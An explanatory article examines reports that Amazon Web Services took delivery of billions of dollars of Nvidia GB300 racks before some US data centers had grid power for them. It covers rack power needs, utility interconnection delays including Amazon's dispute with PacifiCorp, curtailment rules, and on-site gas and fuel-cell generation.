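# Amazon's Nvidia AI chips and the data centers not yet able to power them

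## What was reported in October 2026, and what an AI server rack needs

Around 20 October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) was receiving billions of dollars' worth of server racks from the chipmaker Nvidia before some of its US data centers had the power to run them. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing division. It rents computing to other companies over the internet from data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. A growing part of that business is artificial intelligence, which runs on specialized chips that need far more electricity than ordinary servers do. A rack is a cabinet of servers that the operator receives, powers and cools as one unit.

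### The report and Amazon's reply

Business Insider based its report on internal Amazon emails from August 2026, people familiar with the matter, and a recording of a September staff meeting. The details below come from other outlets' accounts of that report.

In August, AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks at US facilities before their final deployment, according to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), an article in the American Bazaar. According to one email, a further $3 billion worth was expected every month "for the foreseeable future". The racks were to arrive under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, in which Amazon takes ownership of finished racks before they reach the data center where they will run. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but too little power to turn them on, so the racks had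 to go into intermediary warehouses. At least one AWS team did not yet have "a clear forecasted path" for installing the hardware it was due to receive, according to one email.

Amazon accepts the scarce racks and pays for them sooner because another buyer might otherwise get them, as SecurityDog (2026) explains in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* on the German technology forum NRDLY.

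The sums are large even for Amazon, but they are a modest part of its spending. The company plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers, in 2026. If deliveries kept to the emailed forecast of $5 billion in August and $3 billion in each of the next four months, they would total $17 billion by the end of the year, or roughly 8% of the planned spending.

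In response to the report, an Amazon spokesperson said the company regularly stores finished hardware in warehouses near the sites where it will be installed. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* quotes the spokesperson calling this "best business practice". The fullest account of the response is in Chinese, in *“恭喜你把现金流搞成负的！”亚马逊AI基建烧钱内幕曝光* by 黄 (2026) for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. It adds Amazon's explanation that keeping the hardware close lets crews install it as soon as the power is ready. The spokesperson also denied that Amazon as a whole lacks a clear plan for deploying its equipment.

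The email and Amazon's denial can both be true, because the email concerned at least one team in August and the denial concerned the whole company in October. A logistics team may have had no installation dates for the racks on its list while planners elsewhere in the company had them, or got them some weeks later. Amazon also defended staging, the trade's word for holding finished racks in a warehouse near the data center. Operators have long kept hardware near their sites, but that defense doesn't address the change in August, when Amazon began taking ownership of the hardware earlier.

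### How well founded the claims are

The dollar figures and the remark about the missing path come from the August emails, which Business Insider's reporters reviewed. Amazon neither confirms nor disputes the sums in any of the relayed accounts.

The central claim, that some sites had room for racks but not the electricity to run them, is less well supported. Sunil and 黄 both attribute it to people familiar with the matter, whom Business Insider did not name. Nobody has published the number of such sites, their locations or the size of the shortfall at any of them. Amazon's reply lends the claim some support, because if the company stores hardware so that crews can install it once power arrives, at least some hardware is waiting for power.

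The September recording is a different kind of evidence because the speakers are named executives. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who heads infrastructure at AWS, told staff that the company's forecasts were changing almost daily, including when data centers would be ready and how much equipment to stock beforehand. John Felton, the chief financial officer of AWS, joked at the same meeting that Kalyanaraman had turned Amazon's free cash flow negative. The remark about forecasts is consistent with the email about the missing path, though it describes a plan that keeps changing rather than the lack of one.

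**The $5 billion and $3 billion figures are the value of expected deliveries, not a count of idle racks.** The emails were forecasts, and no outlet has reported how many racks arrived in August, September or October, or how long a rack stays in a warehouse. A rack that waits four days and one that waits eight months both pass through Early Rack Receipt and add the same amount to the monthly figure, but only the second is much of a problem. The headline of Sunil's article describes $5 billion of servers as sitting idle, although that figure is a forecast of arrivals and the article itself does not make that claim.

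All the outlets that carried the story depend on Business Insider, so their number adds little evidence. Business Insider published two articles, one about the recorded meeting and its cash-flow joke (linked by SecurityDog) and one about Nvidia chips and power shortages (linked by TechSpot). 黄 dates the reporting to 19 October and was relaying it by the afternoon of 20 October, Beijing time. 东方财富网's one-line newswire item, *亚马逊云服务预计将获得价值50亿美元的英伟达GB300机架* (2026), followed in the early hours of 21 October in Beijing, the afternoon of 20 October in New York, and contained only the $5 billion figure.

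SecurityDog's summary and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* (2026) came out later on 21 October. The IBTimes UK headline is blunter than the article's own summary, in which AWS was "reportedly" receiving hardware before some facilities were ready. The American Bazaar followed on 23 October and TechSpot on 24 October.

The secondhand accounts contain some errors. Sunil gets the infrastructure chief's first name wrong, giving it as Prashant. 黄 puts Amazon's free cash flow a year earlier at $1.818 billion and Sunil puts it at $18.2 billion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Neither error affects the main claims, but they are a reason to prefer figures that several accounts share, such as the $5 billion, the $3 billion a month and the $220 billion.

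TechSpot and Sunil both use "dark GPUs", a press term for AI chips that a company has bought but is not running, whether for lack of power or another reason. Microsoft drew similar attention before Amazon did. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was the company's biggest problem and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

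### What AWS sells

AWS customers rent time on machines that AWS owns and reach them over a network, usually paying by the hour or under a contract of a year or more. AWS can therefore bill only for sellable capacity, which is computing that is installed, powered, connected to the network and has passed its tests. It cannot bill for a rack in a warehouse.

The important part of an AI rack is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which began as chips for drawing images. They do very large numbers of simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of a modern AI model's computation. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. Answering users' questions with a finished model takes fewer at a time, but continues for as long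 as the model has users.

AWS has rented out the GB300 generation since 2 December 2025, when it published *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). EC2 is AWS's server rental service, and UltraServer is its name for a group of servers that works as a single machine. AWS advertises 1.5 times the GPU memory of the earlier GB200 version and 1.5 times its computing speed in FP4, a compact number format that suits AI models. The announcement lists no price and directs customers to a sales representative. The racks in the August emails were the same machine, which AWS had by then been renting out for eight months.

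Amazon also designs its own accelerator, Trainium, at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs* describes work on a shared rack design that could combine Trainium chips with Nvidia GPUs. The October reporting concerned only Nvidia racks, but Trainium racks in the same building draw on the same power supply. A site can therefore run short of power for Nvidia racks because Amazon has allocated it to its own chips.

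### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

News articles about data centers often confuse megawatts with megawatt-hours. A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. It equals 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour.

A rack that draws 140 kW uses 140 kilowatt-hours, or 0.14 MWh, in an hour. Running constantly for a year, it uses about 1,230 MWh, as much as more than a hundred average American homes.

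The shortage in the October reports is of megawatts. A utility supplies a data center through a grid connection, which consists of the lines, the substation and a contract for a stated number of megawatts that the site may not exceed at any moment. If a building already uses its full connection, the company cannot raise that limit by buying megawatt-hours from a wind farm in another state. It also cannot save unused power from the night to start more racks in the morning unless it installs batteries, which only shift the load by a few hours.

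This also explains how a building can have space and no power. Ordinary server racks draw perhaps 10 kW each, so a hall with 10 MW for its servers could feed 1,000 of them and would be designed with floor space to match. The same 10 MW feeds only about 71 AI racks at 140 kW each, which would leave more than nine-tenths of the rack positions empty. It is unknown whether this happened at the AWS sites, since a new hall can also have space but too little power when a utility is late with a substation and has delivered only part of the supply. But "room for more racks" is weak evidence of a planning mistake, because spare floor space is expected with equipment this dense.

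### The GB300 rack

The product's full name is GB300 NVL72. Dell, which builds the racks and has delivered them to the cloud company CoreWeave, describes a liquid-cooled system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 of its Grace processors. These are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. Eighteen trays each hold four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. NVLink lets all 72 GPUs exchange data fast enough for software to treat them as one very large accelerator, which helps with models too big for a single chip's memory.

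It also means that installing half a rack makes little sense. An operator short of power can install fewer racks or cap the chips' speed, but it cannot spread the 72 GPUs across several older, lower-power cabinets without giving up much of what it paid for.

Each of the rack's 72 GPUs can draw up to about 1.4 kW, for a total of around 100 kW. The CPUs, switches, network cards and power conversion losses bring a busy rack to roughly 130 to 140 kW. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Air moving at a practical speed cannot carry that much heat out of one cabinet, so coolant flowing through metal plates fixed to the hottest chips removes most of it, and fans remove the rest. The building must therefore have pipes, pumps and heat exchangers in place before the rack can start, so a hall with only air cooling cannot run it, even with ample electricity.

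Weight is a smaller problem, but a loaded rack weighs about a tonne and a half on a footprint of less than one square meter, which is more than many older raised floors can support.

Price is the least certain input, because Nvidia publishes no list price and what a buyer of Amazon's size pays is confidential. Estimates for a complete rack mostly fall between $3 million and $4 million, or roughly $42,000 to $56,000 for each GPU and its share of the rack's other hardware. The network between racks, storage and the building cost extra.

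| Property of one GB300 rack | Working value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
| Central processors | 36 Grace CPUs |
| Power draw when busy | 130 to 140 kW |
| Cooling | Liquid for most of the heat, air for the rest |
| Weight | About 1.5 tonnes |
| Price | $3 million to $4 million (estimate) |

The next table uses these values to convert the dollar amounts in the August emails into numbers of racks and megawatts of power. It allows 140 kW per rack and assumes that the dollar amounts cover only the racks.

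| Expected deliveries | At $4 million a rack | At $3 million a rack |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (August 2026) | 1,250 racks, 90,000 GPUs, 175 MW | 1,670 racks, 120,000 GPUs, 233 MW |
| $3 billion (each later month) | 750 racks, 54,000 GPUs, 105 MW | 1,000 racks, 72,000 GPUs, 140 MW |

In an efficient data center, cooling and other building loads add about 10% to 20% to the racks' own power draw, so one month's racks, worth $3 billion, would need a grid supply of roughly 115 to 170 MW.

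That amount is possible for a company with Amazon's holdings. The research firm Cleanview estimates that Amazon operates 13.9 GW of data center capacity in the United States and has another 44 GW in development across 16 states. The August racks would take between 1% and 2% of the capacity in operation. A full year of deliveries at $3 billion a month would take 9% to 12%, not counting cooling. But most of the existing capacity is presumably busy with other customers' work, so new racks have to go mainly where new power is arriving. Each monthly delivery needs another hundred megawatts or more, with liquid cooling ready at the same location, and a late substation can hold up a site however much capacity Amazon has in total.

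The pace is unlikely to slow soon. StorageReview reports an agreement for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs at AWS in 2027 and 2028. That averages about 83,000 a month, compared with the 54,000 to 72,000 a month implied by the August forecast. Even if each new GPU drew no more power than the present ones, together they would need nearly 4 GW.

### From order to sale

Amazon orders racks while the first two of these steps are still under way, because all three take a long time.

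1. **Power.** Amazon secures a grid connection of a stated number of megawatts, or finds another supply to use until the connection is ready.
2. **Building.** Contractors put up the halls and fit the electrical and cooling systems. Energization follows, the moment at which the site, or part of it, first receives power it may use.
3. **Delivery.** The manufacturer finishes the racks and Amazon takes ownership, at the data center or, under Early Rack Receipt, before they get there.
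4. **Staging.** Racks that arrive ahead of their site wait in a warehouse nearby.
5. **Installation.** Technicians move the racks into the hall, connect power, coolant and network, and test them.
6. **Sale.** AWS offers the finished capacity to customers and begins to bill for it.

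## Getting a grid connection large enough for the site

A rack arrives within months of the order, and contractors can build a data hall in a year or two. A new grid connection of at least 100 MW often takes longer than either, because the utility may have to run lines across land it does not own and enlarge substations that serve other customers. In 2024 Dominion Energy told developers that they could wait up to seven years to connect the biggest new sites. Dominion is the main utility in northern Virginia, where AWS has its largest group of data centers. By December 2025, Amazon had been waiting four and a half years at one Oregon campus, which was still on a temporary supply.

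### From request to contract

A large customer first sends the utility a request with the site's location, the megawatts it will need at full size and the date it wants them. The utility's engineers add that load to a computer model of the grid and run it for the hottest and coldest hours of the year, each time with a major line or transformer out of service. If another line overloads or the voltage drops too far, they work out which upgrades would prevent it and how much they would cost.

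Whether a site can get a large enough connection depends heavily on the other projects in the queue. A project that applied earlier may take the last spare capacity on a line, and if it withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects behind it. Many projects withdraw because developers often request power for one building from several utilities and keep the best offer. AEP Ohio, the utility for the Columbus area, had about 30 GW of data center requests before the state's regulator tightened the utility's terms in July 2025. About 13 GW remained once developers had to commit money.

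Public records in Oregon show in unusual detail the contracts that follow a request. In October 2025 Amazon Data Services, the subsidiary that develops Amazon's data centers, filed a complaint against PacifiCorp, an electric utility that operates there as Pacific Power. The case, *Amazon Data Services, Inc. v. PacifiCorp* (Oregon Public Utility Commission, 2025), concerns four campuses with the project names Specialized, Litespeed, Pivot and Gray. In its answer, PacifiCorp (2025) confirms the dates in this table.

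| Campus | Study agreement | Engineering and materials agreement | Service contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 14 June 2021 | 22 October 2021 | 15 July 2022 |
| Litespeed | 14 June 2021 | 2 February 2022 | 12 May 2023 |
| Pivot | 10 August 2021 | 23 October 2021 and 8 December 2023 | None by December 2025 |
| Gray | 3 October 2022 | 8 December 2023 | None by December 2025 |

Under the study agreement, PacifiCorp did preliminary design work and estimated the cost, at Amazon's expense. Under the engineering agreement, Amazon paid in advance for detailed engineering and materials with long delivery times. PacifiCorp regards both agreements as preparatory and says they gave Amazon no right to electricity, but Amazon argues that they obliged the utility to negotiate a service contract next. The service contract commits PacifiCorp to build the connection and supply the campus. Amazon got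 one after 13 months at Specialized and 23 months at Litespeed, but still had none at Pivot more than four years after the study agreement.

Most of the customer's financial obligations come from the service contract. Amazon agreed to pay the actual cost of the grid improvements and then regulated rates for its electricity, with a minimum charge regardless of how much it used. PacifiCorp says it paid nearly $100 million for transmission upgrades under the Specialized contract alone.

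Several states have raised the minimum charges so that households do not pay for equipment built for a data center that never fills. AEP Ohio's 2025 terms require new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period. A site that reserves 200 MW but can run only 60 MW of equipment would pay as if it used 170 MW. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved 14-year contracts for Dominion's largest new customers, with minimum charges of 85% for lines and substations and 60% for generation.

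These terms raise costs for a company whose data halls are late. They may also shorten the wait for a company with firm plans, because speculative projects ahead of it drop out of the queue.

Amazon has also urged Virginia's regulators to let the largest data center companies voluntarily pay for the grid upgrades that serve their own campuses, as Авдеев (2026) reported in *Электрическая «выделенка» для ЦОД* for the Russian technology site ServerNews. A company of Amazon's size can raise the money for a substation more easily than most utilities can, but the substation still needs land, permits and transformers.

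Regulators can approve a finished contract comparatively quickly. PacifiCorp, which trades in Utah as Rocky Mountain Power, applied there on 10 February 2026 for approval of a contract with a large customer. The Utah Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Settlement and Denying Motion for Access to Materials* (2026) approved it on 10 April, 59 days later and one day inside the 60-day limit in state law. The 59 days don't include the negotiations, which were never completed at Pivot and Gray.

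### From contract to full load

The utility then builds the connection. High-voltage lines carry power to a substation beside the campus, where transformers lower the voltage for the buildings. For Litespeed, PacifiCorp has to build two substations and a 500-kilovolt line. Portland General Electric, a neighboring utility, has to expand its substation at the other end of that line.

PacifiCorp also needs transmission service, the right to send electricity over lines it doesn't own. It has bought this service for Litespeed from Portland General Electric and from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's high-voltage grid. It may also have to build or buy more generation. A delay in any of these can hold up the campus, and neither Amazon nor PacifiCorp controls all of them.

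This equipment would supply Litespeed with power but provide no second path if part of it failed. PacifiCorp plans to add that redundancy with another substation and 30 more miles of 500-kilovolt line, but Idaho Power also has to finish Boardman to Hemingway, a separate long-distance line. Without redundancy, a single fault could cut off a whole campus, so a campus can receive the megawatts in its contract and still not be reliable enough for AWS to put paying customers there.

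When the equipment passes its tests, the utility energizes the substation, but it rarely makes the full contracted amount of power available that day. Large contracts contain a load ramp, a schedule that raises the permitted megawatts over several years as the utility completes upgrades and the customer fills its data halls. The next table shows how a ramp limits the number of racks at a hypothetical campus with a 300 MW contract, assuming each rack needs 161 kW with cooling and other building loads included.

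| Year after energization | Permitted load | GB300 racks the campus can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 MW | 370 |
| 2 | 120 MW | 750 |
| 3 | 200 MW | 1,240 |
| 4 | 300 MW | 1,860 |

This campus would not have enough power until its fourth year to run the estimated 1,250 or more racks that AWS expected in August 2026, even if contractors had finished every hall in the first year. If a late power line kept the campus at 60 MW for a second year, about 380 racks ordered for that year would have floor space but no electricity. Some AWS sites reportedly have the same problem, though nobody has published a load ramp for any of them.

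### Power that AWS has secured but may not get

AWS has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", according to 龙's account of Business Insider's reporting. It tracks transmission bottlenecks, curtailment requirements and "use it or lose it" clauses, under which Amazon can lose reserved grid power if a project misses a milestone.

The dashboard's name shows that AWS managers do not count power as certain even after they have secured it. But the source doesn't give the number of megawatts or sites on the dashboard, and a company with dozens of gigawatts in development would want such a list even if only a few of its projects were in trouble.

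### Amazon's dispute with PacifiCorp

Amazon and PacifiCorp signed power contracts for two Oregon campuses and spent heavily on them, then disagreed about whether the power was available. In its complaint to the Oregon Public Utility Commission, Amazon alleged that PacifiCorp was supplying the Specialized campus with significantly less power than promised and the Litespeed campus with none, and that the shortfall had forced Amazon to limit operations at both. It also alleged that PacifiCorp would not offer contracts for Pivot and Gray unless Amazon gave up its rights under the two existing contracts.

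PacifiCorp has the exclusive right to serve the area, so Amazon could not buy power from a neighboring utility. Amazon therefore asked the commission either to make PacifiCorp deliver the power or to remove the campuses from PacifiCorp's territory so that another utility could serve them.

PacifiCorp denied any breach in its answer of 19 December 2025. It said that Specialized had never drawn the full amount of power available under its load ramp, and that Amazon had never told the utility in 2024 or 2025 that it needed more than it was getting. PacifiCorp said it could have supplied the full amount in both years.

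Low power use at Specialized does not show who is right, because a campus would use less than its contract allows whether it could not get more power or had not finished its halls. The public versions of both filings redact the megawatts, so outsiders cannot see how large the gap between contracted and actual use was, or whether it grew as the contract's allowance ramped up.

PacifiCorp conceded that it needs to build another substation and a 230-kilovolt line to meet the full contract amount at Specialized in the future, with redundancy. It identified these only after signing the contract, which does not specify who pays for them. This helps to explain Amazon's concern, because some of the contracted power depended on equipment neither side had planned for.

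PacifiCorp admitted that the Litespeed campus had no power when Amazon filed its complaint on 30 October. By the 19 December filing, PacifiCorp was supplying bridging power, a temporary supply used until the permanent connection is ready. The company said it had agreed to provide more bridging power than the contract required and could have started earlier if Amazon had been ready to receive it.

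PacifiCorp put the delay to the permanent supply at about 15 months and gave these causes:

- **Land.** One landowner held all but one parcel of the property that PacifiCorp needed for a substation and power lines. Negotiations began in May 2023, and PacifiCorp completed the agreements in February 2025.
- **Site preparation.** Amazon had to hand over a graded site for the substation beside the campus. In January 2025 its contractor had not started and was waiting for Amazon's approval. PacifiCorp received the site on 18 March 2025.
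- **Another utility's work.** Portland General Electric's schedule for expanding its substation determines the current date for permanent service.

PacifiCorp blames Amazon and third parties for the delay, but its own timeline weakens that account. In June 2023, the schedules it shared with Amazon already showed a later date. That was a month after the companies signed the contract and a year and a half before the warning about the grading. It was also responsible for acquiring the land, even if the landowner was difficult. PacifiCorp still may not have breached the contract, which it argues excuses delays by Amazon or third parties. If it is right, Amazon could be without its power for more than a year and have no claim for the delay.

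The companies also disagree about a tax charge. A utility can owe income tax on money that a customer contributes toward grid equipment. In April 2024, PacifiCorp began adding 32.6% to contributions for projects of $20 million or more to cover that tax. Amazon has refused to pay the charge under the Specialized and Litespeed contracts, which it signed before the policy existed and which do not mention such a charge by name. PacifiCorp replies that the charge is part of the "actual cost" Amazon agreed to pay, and that Amazon accepted the policy in two further Litespeed agreements in early 2025.

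In early 2024 PacifiCorp proposed replacing the separate contracts with a single agreement for all four campuses, because it considered its usual process unsuited to so much load on such a short timetable. The companies negotiated for more than a year. PacifiCorp made a final offer in July 2025, but Amazon did not accept it.

By then Oregon had enacted House Bill 3546, known as the POWER Act, which took effect in June 2025 and applies to data centers able to use 20 MW or more. It requires contracts that keep other customers from paying the cost of serving those data centers. PacifiCorp asked the commission to apply the law to all four campuses and to make Amazon pay for the upgrades, transmission service and new generation the campuses need. PacifiCorp's *Partial Motion to Dismiss*, filed with its answer, asked the commission to dismiss the request to move the campuses to another utility.

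It is unclear whether the Oregon Public Utility Commission has since ruled on the complaint or the companies have settled. In a separate case, the commission approved terms for future data centers in PacifiCorp's territory, which it announced on 16 November in *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026). Each large data center will sign its own agreement with the utility and pay the cost of its service. Very large ones will also pay a surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $8.8 million a year for a site that draws a constant 100 MW.

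The decision favors PacifiCorp's view of who should pay for new campuses, and Pivot and Gray may eventually count as new campuses. It does not resolve whether PacifiCorp owed Amazon more power under the 2022 and 2023 contracts.

Litespeed has taken far longer than Amazon's usual timetable. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that AWS typically spends money on land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. At Litespeed, 54 months passed between the study agreement and PacifiCorp's answer, and the permanent connection was still under construction.

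### Curtailment

Curtailment is a required cut in a customer's power use when the grid is short of power. Utilities build lines and power plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of that equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to curtailment in those peak hours can sometimes connect years earlier, because the utility does not have to finish every upgrade first. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on about 76 GW of new load if the new customers curtailed 0.25% of the energy they would otherwise use in a year.

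That loss of energy is small but awkward for a cloud company. An AI developer can save its progress and pause a training run for two hours, but a customer running a public chatbot cannot pause it, and AWS has promised that customer continuous service. Unless the site has its own backup supply, AWS can sell the affected megawatts only for work that can be interrupted.

Officials at the utility Entergy warned that they would have to start taking Amazon's existing Mississippi data centers off the grid at peak times to supply other customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Such cutoffs can reduce the usable power of an existing site as well as delay a new one.

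When power was short during a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

New rules for large loads could make such cuts a normal condition of connecting. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, wants to cut power to some new data centers first in a shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. The proposal applies to those that need 50 MW or more and have not brought their own generation. A site reaches 50 MW with only about 310 GB300 racks, so the proposal would cover most new halls built for them. Older data centers would lose power later than new ones, so a megawatt at an existing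 site would be more valuable to AWS than a megawatt at a new one.

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires customers that want 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. Both requirements should shorten the wait by removing duplicate requests from the queue. Large sites that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their load in an emergency.

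Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed in October 2025 that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set national terms for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid. The proposal offered faster studies to customers that accept curtailment. Faster studies would help most where paperwork causes the delay, and much less at a site like Litespeed, which is waiting for another utility to enlarge a substation.

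Large data center companies and utilities agree on the principle but have no standard contract. The companies want power soon and the utilities want to connect them, but they still lack common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). Until they have them, each site has to negotiate how often the utility may cut its power, for how long and with how much notice. A company with dozens of projects may have different terms for each, which is a good reason to track curtailment on a dashboard.

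### Use-it-or-lose-it clauses

A utility that reserves 200 MW for an unfinished campus cannot promise that capacity to anyone else, so it may attach milestones to the reservation, such as buying the land, paying a deposit, handing over the substation site or reaching a set load by a set date. If the customer misses one, the utility can reduce the reservation or give it to the next project in the queue.

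The customer can miss a milestone because of its own delay or someone else's. If a data hall lacks electricians or a transformer, it will not draw power on the agreed date, and the reservation may lapse just before the hall is ready. The customer then has to apply again and may be placed behind projects that began years later.

Such clauses could give Amazon a reason to keep finished racks near a site before its power arrives. If the utility energizes a hall in March and the contract requires 60 MW of load by June, racks that arrive in September are too late. Amazon has not given this reason, and the source does not identify the sites where these clauses apply.

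Low use can weaken a customer's position even without a forfeiture clause. PacifiCorp argues that Amazon has given up some of its claims over Specialized, partly because Amazon did not use the full contract amount when it was available. The commission may reject that argument, but a company that wants to keep its contracted power still has a reason to use it as early as it can.

### How much power AWS has

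In October 2025, Amazon reported adding 3.8 GW of power over the previous 12 months. In his letter, Jassy reported 3.9 GW for calendar 2025. The two periods overlap by about nine months, so the figures cannot be added together, but their similarity suggests a steady pace. Jassy also forecasts that AWS will double its total power capacity by the end of 2027.

Outside estimates provide some of the figures that Amazon doesn't. According to 龙, Cleanview's count of 13.9 GW of capacity in operation makes Amazon the largest data center operator in the United States, with 69% more than Microsoft and roughly twice as much as Google or Meta. Testa (2026), in *Discussing data centers' grid impacts with Amazon Web Services*, puts the grid power supplied to all US data centers in 2025, including leased buildings and cryptocurrency mining, at about 64.4 GW, nearly three times the 2020 level.

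| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 GW | Amazon | Power capacity AWS added in the year to October 2025 |
| 3.9 GW | Amazon | Power capacity AWS added in calendar 2025 |
| 13.9 GW | Cleanview | Amazon's US data center capacity in operation |
| 44 GW | Cleanview | Amazon's US data center capacity in development |
| 64.4 GW | Testa | Grid power supplied to all US data centers in 2025 |

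Amazon's figures cover all of AWS, while Cleanview's cover only the United States. Amazon does not define "power capacity" in its letter, so the additions might include power that has reached a site before the data halls can use it. Jassy wrote that AWS earns revenue from capacity as fast as it installs it. That can be true while racks sit in warehouses, because they are not yet installed.

The 44 GW in development is more than three times what Amazon operates in the country, and at the 2025 rate of additions AWS would need about 11 years to build it all. The total must therefore include sites that are many years from getting power, and some may never get it. It reflects Amazon's plans and has little bearing on where a rack delivered this winter could run.

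To meet its doubling target, AWS would have to add capacity faster than it did in 2025. At 3.9 GW a year, it would add 7.8 GW in 2026 and 2027, which would double its capacity only if it started with 7.8 GW, and it probably started with more. If AWS added 3 to 4 GW of Cleanview's 13.9 GW during 2026, it had about 10 GW operating in the United States alone at the end of 2025. Doubling that in two years means adding around 5 GW a year, plus enough to double its capacity abroad. This is a rough calculation from two sources that may count capacity differently, but the gap is wide enough that the target looks demanding under most assumptions.

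Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Jassy projected growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years at 40% would nearly double sales. To meet that projection, AWS needs to come close to its power target unless it earns much more from each megawatt.

Amazon's managers have been too optimistic about capacity before. In 2023 Kalyanaraman, the AWS infrastructure chief, told Jassy that AWS's capacity shortage would end by 2027, according to 龙. Amazon now expects demand to exceed its available capacity in 2027 as well.

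## Getting power before the grid connection is ready

A developer whose racks will arrive before full grid service can generate electricity on site, accept grid power that the utility may cut when demand is high, or install the racks in a building that already has power. Amazon has tried several of these. Among its deals for generation on or beside a campus, only the one at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is known to have delivered any power. The fuel cells for its campus in Hilliard, Ohio, are due in the fall of 2027. Its gas plant in West Texas had reached only the land-clearing stage in July 2026, and Amazon is still in talks about another in Pennsylvania.

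The sizes, times and costs in this table are rough, and the times assume that the site already has a gas line if it needs one.

| Option | Typical size | Time to first power | Cost against grid supply | Main permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines or engines | 50 to 350 MW, a few in gigawatts | Under a year if rented, three years or more for large new turbines | Higher, partly because of spare units | Air permit, often state siting approval |
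| Fuel cells | 25 to 700 MW | 1 to 2.5 years | Much higher if used only briefly | Air permit, often state siting approval |
| Batteries | 50 to 200 MW for 2 to 4 hours | About a year | An addition to the grid bill | Local building and fire permits |
| Site beside a power plant | 300 to 1,000 MW | 1 to 3 years | Similar, or lower without grid charges | Zoning, federal approval of the connection |
| Flexible connection | Up to the full request | Sometimes years before guaranteed service | Similar, plus interrupted work | Utility contract, sometimes a regulator's approval |
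| Leased space | 10 to 300 MW | Months to about a year | Rent of around $1.2 million per MW a year, building included | Mostly the landlord's |

### Gas turbines and engines

A gas turbine burns natural gas and drives a generator with the hot exhaust. Piston engines do the same job in smaller units. Turbines on trailers are the quickest to install. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought some to its Memphis data center in 2024 and ran turbines there for about a year before the county issued an air permit for 15 of them.

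xAI still has most of the roughly 2 GW of on-site power now running at data centers, according to CTV News. In March 2026, developers had plans for about 114 GW of on-site power, of which about 7.5 GW was under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Turbine deliveries are the main obstacle for larger plants. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, said in 2025 that its heavy-duty models were sold out through 2028. Utilities and data center developers compete for the same turbines. American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, has secured about 13 GW of turbines for deployment through 2031, according to *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026). AEP has also agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of linear generators, which make electricity by moving magnets back and forth through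 coils. That order is spread over eight years, or about 200 MW a year, so it will not relieve the shortage quickly.

A plant without a grid connection also needs spare capacity, because no other supply can replace a failed turbine and because thousands of GPUs working in step can change their power draw by tens of megawatts in under a second. Two recent approvals in Ohio show the usual scale. In 2025 the Ohio Power Siting Board approved a 200 MW gas plant for a single data center (*OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025). In February 2026 it approved a 350 MW plant with about 120 MW of batteries (*OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant*, 2026).

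Amazon's own gas project is far larger. In August 2026 the company confirmed that it had acquired GW Ranch, a site in Pecos County, Texas, for its first off-grid data center campus, according to the Cleanview article *Scoop* (Thomas, 2026). The air permit lists 35 turbines with a combined rating of up to 7.65 GW, but a delivered output of 5 GW. Much of the difference is presumably spare capacity, and if so Amazon will be paying for about 1.5 MW of turbines for every megawatt it can use. An Amazon spokesperson said the company would pay the full cost of powering the campus, according to *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026).

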